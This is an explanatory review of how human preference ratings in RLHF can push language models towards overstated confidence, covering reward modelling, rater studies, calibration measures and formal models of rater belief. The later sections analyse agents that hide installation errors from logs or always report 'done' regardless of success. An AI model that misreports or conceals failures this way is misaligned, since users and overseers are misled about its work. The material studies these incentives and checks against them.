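# Human preference ratings and overstated confidence in language models

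## Preference training, and what counts as overstating oneself

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on a vast amount of text. The resulting base model is fluent but as likely to continue a question as to answer it, so developers turn it into an assistant through several further stages, together called post-training. In one of these stages, people read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and training then moves the model towards the sort of answer they pick. This is preference training, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

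Assistants that have gone through preference training often overstate themselves. They give wrong answers without expressing doubt, claim abilities they lack, and say that code works when it doesn't. One explanation is that raters mark down answers that admit doubt, a reward model trained to predict the raters' choices learns to score such answers low, and the language model trained on those scores stops expressing doubt. Testing this explanation requires knowing how preference training works and what "overstating" means, because researchers have measured several different things under that name.

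### One preference pair, from rater to model

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the classic recipe into three steps. Developers first train the base model on example answers until it reliably answers questions, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then collect human choices between answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. Current post-training adds other signals, such as automatic checks and AI judges, but human ratings enter through these three steps.

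Suppose the prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the SFT model produces two answers. Answer A reads "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of construction." Answer B reads "I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain." If a rater picks A, the dataset gains one preference pair, made up of the prompt, A labelled chosen, and B labelled rejected. The pair usually doesn't include the reason for the choice, and the rater may never have checked the date. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are not ground truth in the way that a mathematics answer key is, because two reasonable raters may disagree, and a rater may reward confidence in an answer that is wrong.

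The reward model is typically a copy of the SFT model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r, for a given prompt and answer. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry rule, a model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any score gap into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50 per cent, a gap of 1 about 73 per cent, a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. For each preference pair the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

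loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it assigns a probability of 73 per cent to the rater's choice of A, and the loss is 0.31. Had the rater picked B, the loss would have been 1.31, and training would have pushed the two scores harder and in the opposite direction. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes that the loss carries information only about whether an answer should outscore another answer to the same prompt, not about whether it is good in absolute terms. Training therefore favours one answer over the other even when both are wrong.

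In the last step, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm (traditionally proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular alternative that skips the reward model and learns directly from the preference pairs.

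How far does this step move the model? Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked this out for a neighbouring fault, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They start from the ideal solution of the training problem, which PPO only approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β is how strongly training pushes towards reward. In the canal example, assume that A and B were equally likely before training and that the reward gap is 1, which is what a reward model would learn from raters who pick A over B 73 per cent of the time. The trained model then gives A rather than B 73 per cent of the time if β is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if β is 3. Training can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into a near-fixed habit of the model without anyone intending it.

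Shapira and colleagues also prove that, in general, a trait becomes more common after training exactly when it correlates positively with e^(β × r) among the starting model's answers. They study agreement with the user, but the theorem holds for any bounded measurement of an answer, including whether it contains the words "I think".

### What a single choice leaves open

The rater's choice of A provides one bit of information, but A differs from B in at least three ways: it expresses no doubt, it gives the month, and it mentions how long construction took. The choice is equally consistent with a rater who dislikes "I think" and one who wanted the extra detail and hardly noticed the doubt.

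Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe this as a general weakness of learning from choices. A person told that a student chose Brown University over Penn State would guess that small classes played a part, not alphabetical order. The standard Bradley-Terry model treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one training step on a pair changes the weights in proportion to the difference between the two answers' features. If the preferred answer, A, has one unit more detail and one unit less doubt than B, the step raises the weight on detail and lowers the weight on doubt by the same amount, regardless of which difference the rater cared about.

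More pairs help, provided that the features vary independently in some of them. Pairs in which the more detailed answer also expresses more doubt would show whether raters care about detail or doubt. But if the SFT model mostly hedges when its answer is poor, raters who penalise only poor answers will still produce a dataset in which hedged answers tend to lose. A reward model fitted to that dataset could then penalise "I think" before a correct answer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) notes in a footnote that a model can learn a feature that did not cause raters' choices. If both answers in every pair express the same confidence, the ratings provide no evidence about how raters judge doubt, however strongly they feel about it.

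Before chat assistants became common, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reported that learned rewards could look close to the true reward on the training data and still produce bad behaviour once a system optimised for them. Irrelevant features in the data made this considerably more likely. So a reward model that gives doubt low scores is weak evidence that raters dislike doubt, since they may have disliked something that appeared alongside it.

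### Four kinds of self-assessment

A self-assessment is anything a model writes about its own certainty, its abilities or the quality of its work. Four kinds come up in the research, and they are easy to confuse.

Stated confidence is a number or level that a model gives in its answer. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) prompt models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering, which produces lines such as "Confidence: 9". Stated confidence differs from the model's internal probabilities, which researchers read off the network's output layer and an ordinary user never sees. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) also separate in-advance confidence, given before the model attempts a task, from after-the-fact confidence.

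Doubt and certainty also show in ordinary wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) use the linguists' terms "weakener" for a phrase that signals doubt ("I think", "I'm not sure") and "strengthener" for one that signals certainty ("I'm sure"). A plain statement has neither. They compiled 105 weakeners and 76 strengtheners by reading model answers. A model can overstate its certainty just by leaving out its doubt, because people may rely on a plain statement as if it were a confident one. In one experiment, 25 people saw questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an assistant's reply, then decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain openings nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on strengthened ones, but chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time after a weakener.

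Claims about abilities, such as "I can generate images", concern what the system can do in general. They are true or false, with no probability attached. A rater needs to know the system to check them, and knowing the subject of the conversation does not help.

Reports on finished work, such as "all tests pass", have become more important now that models carry out long tasks as agents. Someone can check such a report by running the tests, if they take the trouble. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They had a model inspect a finished code change by an agent built on the same model and estimate the probability that it was correct. This measures stated confidence about finished work, but a model might give a modest number when a researcher asks for one and still write "all tests pass" in its summary to the user.

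Evidence about one of these kinds does not settle the others, partly because they do not share a scale. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean probabilities anywhere from 17 to 89 per cent, so nobody can simply convert a weakener into a number. They also asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in various role-plays, including an employee trying to impress a boss and a suspect under interrogation. Both the accuracy of the models' numerical confidence and how well their wording matched their correctness varied widely between role-plays.

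Raters may also react differently to different kinds of overstatement. Movva and colleagues estimated how much particular features change an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 percentage points less often. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, answers that claimed the model could generate images, instead of stating that it could not, won 3 points less often. The first result fits a general preference for self-assurance, but the second does not. The comparison is loose, since the raters and prompts were different and the first feature mixes doubt with evasion, but it is reason enough not to assume that raters who dislike hedging also like exaggerated claims of ability.

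### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its success: of the answers to which it gives 80 per cent, 80 per cent are right. The usual summary of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error (ECE), the main measure in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. With 100 answers in two groups:

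| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. It doesn't show the direction of the errors, though the model's confidence was too high for the answers at 90 per cent and too low for those at 50 per cent. Overconfidence, meaning mean predicted success minus actual success, keeps the sign. Mean confidence here is 82 per cent and 72 of the 100 answers are right, so overconfidence is 0.10. This is lower than the ECE because the underconfidence at 50 per cent offsets part of the excess at 90 per cent.

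Neither figure measures discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the example, AUROC is only 0.56, because 60 of the 72 right answers have 90 per cent confidence, but so do 20 of the 28 wrong ones.

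A model can discriminate well between right and wrong answers and still be badly overconfident. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and states 95 per cent confidence in every right answer and 85 per cent in every wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, but its mean confidence is 90 per cent and its success rate is 50 per cent, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. A user who knew the pattern could sort the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly, but a user who took the numbers at face value would trust nearly all of them. Conversely, a model that states 50 per cent confidence in every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check.

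Real models show milder versions of both. Barkan and colleagues asked models from three families to predict their success on 1,140 Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were still better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. In the code-review experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex had an ECE of 0.42 and an AUROC of 0.58. A standard statistical rescaling of its estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01 but kept their order, so discrimination stayed as weak as before.

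The difference matters for judging preference training. If training only inflates the confidence numbers a model writes, a developer can scale them back down afterwards. But if it leads the model to write "Confidence: 9" for right and wrong answers alike, the text no longer indicates which answers are more likely to be right, and rescaling can't recover that information.

### Three links

If the ratings are to blame for overstated confidence, then raters prefer confident answers, the reward model learns that preference, and training passes it on to the language model. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. Testing the raters requires pairs of answers that differ in expressed confidence and as little else as possible. Testing the reward model requires its scores for more and less confident versions of the same answer. Raters' choices cannot replace those scores, because a reward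 model's preferences can differ from the raters'. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built answer pairs around five surface features, including length, jargon and vagueness but not confidence. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

Testing whether preference training changes a model requires comparing the same model before and after training. A biased reward does not guarantee a change, because optimisation can only amplify differences that already occur among the starting model's answers. If that model never hedges, for example, training cannot make it hedge less. Shapira and colleagues judge the earlier evidence on sycophancy to be mostly observational and often unable to separate the effect of the reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. Work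 on confidence has a similar gap. Zhou and colleagues are among the few to have examined all three links, but they probed an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and the datasets behind it, while the trained models they compared came from OpenAI and Meta.

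## What raters penalise and what they let pass

Ratings can push a model towards overstating its confidence in two ways. Raters may mark an answer down for admitting doubt. They may also miss errors in an answer that sounds confident, and so leave its unearned confidence unpenalised. Most evidence on how raters treat doubt comes from preference pairs they labelled for other purposes. The best evidence on missed errors comes from an experiment that changed the tone of answers and compared the errors people noticed with those actually present.

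### Hedges in four preference datasets

Zhou and colleagues searched for weakeners and strengtheners in the four datasets used to train an open reward model. Two came from OpenAI, one containing answers to questions and the other summaries. The other two were Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise. Strengtheners were slightly less common in the texts that raters chose than in those they rejected, although the researchers had suspected the opposite.

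| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with this wording won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two because every pair has one chosen and one rejected text. Both differences are statistically significant but tiny. Raters chose a text with a weakener about 47% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

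Zhou and colleagues also compared the types of wording directly. Raters preferred texts with weakeners, such as "I think", 9 per cent less often than plain texts and 8 per cent less often than texts with strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain". The researchers conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favour of certainty. That is correct but incomplete. Raters also preferred plain texts to strengthened ones by 9 per cent, so they favoured texts with no marker of either doubt or certainty.

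Training on these choices would reward a model for dropping its hedges but not for adding emphatic expressions of certainty. The model could still end up overconfident, since readers rely on plain statements about as often as on emphatic ones.

As in the canal example, training can enlarge a small preference. If the 9 per cent is a gap between two win rates, plain texts won about 54.5 per cent of these comparisons and weakened texts 45.5. A Bradley-Terry reward model that learned these rates exactly would score plain texts 0.18 higher. If both wordings are equally likely at the start, the formula for the ideal solution of preference training converts that gap into 63 per cent plain answers when β is 3 and 86 per cent when β is 10.

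It is harder to tell whether raters were reacting to the wording at all. Weakened and strengthened texts lose to plain texts by the same margin, so if wording alone drove raters' choices, the two should have been level with each other. They weren't, so the pairs in the three comparisons probably differ in other ways too. The counts don't control for whether the answer was right or for length, and a longer text has more room for either kind of marker. Zhou and colleagues built their list of phrases from answers to multiple-choice questions, and they warn that other researchers may need to adapt it for other material. In a summary of a news article, for instance, "perhaps" may report the journalist's doubt. One of the four datasets also has "synthetic" in its name, so people may not have supplied all of its labels.

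Most of the pairs have no bearing on the matter, because fewer than one in ten would contain a weakener even if no pair had one on both sides.

### Which features go with winning

Movva and colleagues learn features from the data rather than using a list of phrases, which can cover only what its makers thought of. For each pair in a dataset, they convert both answers into embeddings, long lists of numbers that represent the content of a text, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses this difference in terms of 32 features, of which only about four are active in a typical pair. Each feature is at first just a number, so to find out what it stands for, they give a language model five pairs in which the number is large and ask it what distinguishes the two answers. Another model checks the proposed description on 300 other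 pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's values.

Only then do the raters' choices come in. For each feature, the researchers fit

P(A chosen) = sigmoid(a + b × z + c × d)

where z is how much more strongly A shows the feature than B does, and d is the difference in word count. The length term matters because raters often prefer longer answers. Without it, a one-line "I don't know" might seem to lose because of its doubt when it lost because it was short.

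The results come as changes in win rate. A value of −14 means that, at equal length, an answer's predicted chance of winning is 14 percentage points lower when it shows the feature more than its rival than when the rival shows it more. For two otherwise even answers, that is a split of 43 to 57. These are the features closest to doubt and certainty:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
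|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| LMArena | Claims it can generate images instead of stating that it can't | −3 |
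| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Uses tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

Most of the large penalties that seem to show raters disliking doubt, far more than the phrase counts suggest, went to answers that withheld something. The refusals on LMArena are the clearest case. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found answers that properly refused toxic requests alongside answers that often supplied the toxic content. A voter who picks the second kind of answer wants the content, so the vote is no evidence of how that person would treat "I'm not sure" in an answer to a factual question.

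The HH-RLHF result has a similar problem, since the feature mixes doubt with evasion. When the researchers repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they got closely related features, including one for answers that deflect a question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. Such answers are no use to the person who asked, whereas "I think it opened in 1869, but I'm not certain" gives the date and adds a warning. A rater could reasonably dislike the first kind of answer and have no objection to the second, and the −14 doesn't distinguish between them. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these choices may simply learn to avoid uncertainty.

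The regression includes only one feature at a time alongside length, so if uncertain answers also tend to be vague, it counts the penalty for vagueness as part of the penalty for uncertainty. In HH-RLHF, the features together achieved only 30 per cent of a full reward model's improvement over chance in predicting raters' choices, compared with 93 per cent on LMArena. The researchers suggest that part of the gap may arise because the features don't capture whether an answer was correct for its particular prompt.

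The feature that comes closest to measuring tone alone is tentative language in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety, and raters there did not penalise it. The +3 effect is probably noise, since only 7 of the dataset's 16 features were statistically significant and more than 7 had larger effects. Safety may also have affected the ratings, because a tentative reply to a dangerous request may be a safer one. Still, the result counts against the idea that raters penalise hedging in every dataset.

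PRISM's raters talked to 21 models, often about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They marked down both answers that expressed uncertainty instead of answering and answers that asserted a definitive opinion. They seem to have wanted a substantive reply that didn't take sides. On Reddit, by contrast, the definitive answer gained 8 points. But the Reddit data are upvotes on comments, so they are evidence of what readers like from other people, and only indirect evidence of what raters want from an assistant.

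The 3-point penalty for claiming to generate images is weak evidence that raters dislike exaggerated claims of ability. Only 7 of the 22 LMArena features passed the significance test, and this one almost certainly failed, because ten others had a larger effect and appeared in at least as many pairs. It is safer to conclude that voters showed no measurable preference between a model that claimed the ability and one that denied it.

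Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on mathematics and coding. They had good reason, since correctness might dominate raters' choices on such questions and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. But those are the questions on which one can tell whether an expression of doubt was warranted, so removing them leaves another gap, perhaps the most important one for judging overconfidence. The win rates show how raters treat uncertainty in advice, opinion and conversation, but not how they treat it when an answer can be checked.

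### Errors that raters miss

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and explain how to do things. They then recruited crowdworkers to judge 900 of the resulting texts. One group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten types of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

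Refusing a reasonable request lowered raters' scores most. Factual errors and misstatements of information given in the prompt lowered them much less. A model trained on such scores would be penalised more for declining to answer than for getting a fact wrong.

Part of the reason is probably effort. Refusals are easy to spot, and the crowdworkers agreed closely on them, with a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement fell to 0.64 on factual errors. Finding a factual error requires knowing the subject or looking it up, and people paid to get through many texts have little reason to look things up.

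As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues occasionally showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also rated them as less factual, even though they had been told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that people form an overall impression early and that this influences how they judge specific errors.

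A bad impression may make people see errors that aren't there, so the second experiment varied the tone of the answers to test whether a good impression makes people miss real errors. The researchers added an instruction to the prompt, hidden from the crowdworkers, that told the model to respond either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. Other instructions called for simple or complex language. Crowdworkers again marked errors, this time in 1,500 texts. Because the instructions might change how many errors a text actually contained, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

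Crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, and they missed more of them in assertive answers. The gap between the two groups was smaller for cautious answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The cautious tone, however, led the crowdworkers to think these answers contained more errors.

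This is better evidence about tone than any count of phrases in existing datasets, because the researchers set the tone themselves and estimated the true error rate separately. But it doesn't test hedging alone, because a model told to sound unfamiliar with a topic does more than add "I think". Refusals rose from 3.5 per cent to 24 per cent, and the researchers had to leave them out of the main comparison. The remaining answers also differed in length and content. In addition, the people who estimated the true error rate had also proposed that tone would bias the crowdworkers. They partly concede this limitation by calling their checks not strictly unbiased.

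The experiment may overstate how well raters usually catch factual errors, because its crowdworkers had explicit instructions to look for them. Someone who only has to say which of two answers is better has less reason to check for errors and may miss more.

Hosking and colleagues also found that the more assertive people judged an answer to be, the higher they scored its overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone is weak evidence that tone misleads people, because good answers may give a model more to be assertive about, and readers may call an answer assertive because they already think it good. The evidence that tone does mislead them comes from the comparison of error marks.

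### The confidence heuristic

Psychologists call this pattern the confidence heuristic, meaning that people treat a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the two that examined why, the adviser's confidence affected how knowledgeable the students thought he was.

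Treating confidence as a sign of knowledge makes some sense as a rule of thumb, because people who know a subject usually speak about it with more assurance, and a listener who can't check the facts has little else to go on. The rule fails when someone's confidence doesn't match their knowledge, and the listener then needs feedback to notice.

Tenney and colleagues reported in 2007 that people stop relying on confidence alone once they learn how well a witness's confidence matches the truth. A witness who had been confident about an error lost more credibility than one who had been hesitant about it. Price and Stone's students, in contrast, had to work out each adviser's calibration from a series of probability estimates, which is much harder than noticing a single exposed mistake. This may explain why the students continued to prefer the overconfident adviser.

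Some people discount high confidence even when no mistake has been exposed. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers rate moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, in areas including financial advice and sport. Presumably they reason that anyone who understands an uncertain matter would express some doubt. The same research found that advisers can gain credibility by varying their confidence between forecasts, even when this lowers their average confidence.

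Rating work offers little chance for either correction. A rater compares two answers, chooses one and moves on. Nobody later tells the rater that the confident answer was wrong, so the model doesn't lose credibility as Tenney's witnesses did. And since each pair usually comes from a different conversation, the rater can't see whether a model hedges selectively or hedges everything. The heuristic ought to be strongest under these conditions.

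The format also requires a choice from people who may have no basis for one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many recorded preferences aren't settled preferences. Survey researchers have long known that people will answer questions on which they hold no opinion, often constructing a preference on the spot from whatever stands out. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Their argument concerns judgements of value, and they accept that raters probably hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. But it plausibly extends to a rater who has no idea when the Suez Canal opened, for whom the tone of the two answers may be the main thing that stands out.

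People can use hedges well. After testing how people read an assistant's opening words, Zhou and colleagues ran a game of 50 rounds. In each round, players saw a hard question about a capital city and the assistant's answer, then chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Players got feedback after each round. When the assistant used strengtheners with its right answers and weakeners with its wrong ones, players made the right decision 97 per cent of the time, and after about 20 rounds they were nearly perfect.

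Another group played with an assistant that gave five wrong answers in a confident tone during the first 20 rounds. Those players made the right decision 76 per cent of the time in those rounds and 86 per cent afterwards, although the assistant made no further mistakes of that kind. A third group's assistant was needlessly doubtful about five right answers. These players did worse at first, at 66 per cent, but recovered to 98 per cent. Unlike misplaced doubt, misplaced confidence continued to lower the players' scores after it had stopped. A rater who judges one pair at a time doesn't see this effect, and might well choose the overconfident assistant.

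### When it is reasonable to dislike a hedge

One can defend raters who penalise hedges. "I think Paris is the capital of France" is a bad answer because the fact isn't in doubt, and the hedge misinforms the reader about how far to trust it. A rater who marks it down is asking for better calibration. On this view, a penalty on hedges in preference data is a fault only when the facts warrant the hedge.

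Hedges are also evidence of an answer's quality. When Zhou and colleagues prompted nine models to express their certainty on multiple-choice questions, answers with strengtheners were right 53 per cent of the time and answers with weakeners 32 per cent. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would have been right more often by always picking the more confident answer than by tossing a coin. The 47 per cent win rate for texts with weakeners looks like a mild penalty next to that 21-point gap. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but lower quality could explain the whole penalty for hedged answers in the four datasets.

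The results of Hosking and colleagues are harder to explain this way. Their crowdworkers saw more errors in cautious answers even though these contained fewer, so they were reacting at least partly to the tone.

To separate reasonable raters from biased ones, researchers would have to take pairs of answers that differ only in the hedge and sort them by whether the content is right. It is reasonable to prefer "The canal opened in 1869" to "I think the canal opened in 1869", because the date is correct. The same preference would be a bias if both answers said 1859, because only the hedge might stop a reader from believing the false date. Neither the phrase counts nor the win rates come from such a comparison.

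Even reasonable raters can give misleading ratings if they miss errors. Suppose the content is right in 70 of 100 such pairs and wrong in the other 30. The raters choose the plain version when they believe the content and the hedged version when they don't.

| | Raters spot every error | Raters spot half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version wins when the content is right | 70 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
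| Plain version wins when the content is wrong | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Plain version wins overall | 70 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

The raters in the second column follow a sensible rule and aren't biased against expressions of doubt. They still reward unwarranted confidence in half the cases where the answer is wrong, because they don't notice the mistake. If assertive wording makes mistakes harder to notice, as it did for Hosking's crowdworkers, the share is higher.

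Perfect raters don't remove the problem either. Their choices in the first column favour hedging when the answer is wrong and speaking plainly when it is right. But a reward model can learn that pattern only if it can distinguish the 70 right answers from the 30 wrong ones. If it can't, it can learn only from the bottom row, where the plain version wins 70 times in 100.

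## Claims that raters cannot check

Raters may overlook errors they could have looked up, such as a wrong date, but they cannot check some claims at all. For example, an agent may report that it has installed a program, while the rater sees only the report and perhaps a log. Even a careful rater must then base the rating on a guess about what happened.

The problem is older than chat assistants. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes believed the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they gave good ratings to the wrong behaviour.

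### What the rater scores

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this into a mathematical model. Call everything that happens while an agent works on a task a run. Its true value is what the rater would give it with full knowledge. The rater sees only part of the run, the observation, and forms a belief about the rest, which assigns a probability to each run that might have taken place. The rater then scores the observation by averaging over that belief:

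apparent value = sum over possible runs of (probability the rater gives the run × true value of the run)

The rater's choice between two observations follows the Bradley-Terry rule, using apparent values instead of true ones. So this rater has sound values and applies them consistently, and only the rater's belief can be wrong. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic because real people also make other mistakes.

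Standard preference training ignores raters' beliefs and treats each choice as a judgement of the run itself. Given unlimited comparisons, and provided that the same run always produces the same observation, it learns how valuable runs appear to raters and trains the agent to maximise that apparent value. This applies to DPO as well as to methods with a separate reward model.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install two programs, and the second installation may fail. The agent can run the usual command, which leaves any error message in the log, or add an instruction that discards error messages. A log that doesn't mention the second program could mean that the agent never tried to install it, or that it tried, failed and hid the error. If the rater thinks the second explanation is unlikely, a clean log scores better than one showing an error, and training favours hiding errors.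 Lang and colleagues simulated this with an artificial rater. As they made the rater more suspicious of clean logs, the trained agent switched from hiding errors to using the usual command, at exactly the point the theory predicted.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a run in either direction:

overestimation error = apparent value − true value, or 0 if that is negative

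underestimation error = true value − apparent value, or 0 if that is negative

A policy is an agent's rule for choosing what to do. Averaging these errors over the runs a policy produces gives its average overestimation error and average underestimation error. Lang and colleagues use these averages to define two faults relative to a reference policy. A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and apparent value are both higher than the reference policy's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and true value are both lower.

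Deceptive inflation occurs whenever the agent looks better and the rater overrates it more, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. Overjustification is an odder fault, because the rater ends up better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work, so the supervisor is well informed but there is no time to plan the next steps.

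Their theorem compares two policies, one that is best by apparent value but not by true value, and one that is best by true value but not by apparent value. Relative to the second policy, the first must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. In any single run at most one of the two errors is above zero, so overestimation minus underestimation equals apparent value minus true value. The same holds for averages:

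average overestimation − average underestimation = average apparent value − average true value

The policy that training selects has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the reference policy, so the difference between apparent and true value is larger for it. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have gone up or underestimation must have gone down. If overestimation has gone up, this is deceptive inflation, because the apparent value is also higher. If underestimation has gone down, it is overjustification, because the true value is also lower.

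The theorem doesn't predict which fault will appear or how bad it will be. It also doesn't show that training in practice, with limited data and imperfect optimisation, ever reaches the policy in question.

### An agent that says "done"

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 60 per cent of its runs, that a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that the rater reads only the final report. On reading "done", the rater believes it with probability 0.8. On reading "failed", the rater believes that too, and the run scores 0. (Lang and colleagues set aside agents that simply tell the rater how things went, but their model still fits if the report counts as part of the run.)

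| | Candid reports | Always "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent value | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.80 |
| True value | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.12 |

Always saying "done" raises the agent's ratings by two thirds without getting any more work finished. This is deceptive inflation relative to candid reporting. The theorem doesn't apply yet, because true value here counts only finished work, and both policies finish the same amount.

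Suppose each false "done" does the user 0.5 of harm, because they go on to build on software that doesn't exist. The true value of always saying "done" falls to 0.40, against 0.60 for candid reports. The rater knows about this harm and values each "done" at 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Always saying "done" therefore gets an average rating of 0.70 and candid reporting 0.42, so training favours the policy that is worse for the user.

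The obvious remedy is to check. Go back to the simple version and suppose that a check catches a false "done" with probability q, and that the agent then scores −1. On a failed run, saying "done" earns on average

0.8 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 0.8 − 1.8q

Admitting failure earns 0, so a false claim earns less on average than admitting failure once q, the probability that a check catches the claim, exceeds 0.8 / 1.8, or about 0.44. Checks can therefore remove the incentive to make false claims even if they miss more than half of them.

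This result depends heavily on the penalty. If the agent scores 0 when caught, the same as for an honest admission, a false claim has the higher expected score at any q below 1. With a penalty of 5, catching 14 per cent of false claims is enough to remove that advantage.

The average value of q can also mislead. Suppose checks catch 90 per cent of false claims about code, which someone can run, and none about background research, and half of all failures are of each kind. The average is 45 per cent, just above the threshold. But an agent that can report differently on the two kinds of task still receives the full 0.8 for every false claim about research, so training would make it candid only about code.

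### Raters who discount "done"

Raters might learn that "done" often isn't true. If they come to believe it with probability 0.6, the agent's real success rate, an agent that always says "done" earns 0.60, the true value of its work. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that if the rater knows exactly how the agent behaves and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, apparent value equals true value for every policy. Such a rater would fully believe a candid agent's "done", so that agent would also earn 0.60 and misreporting would gain nothing.

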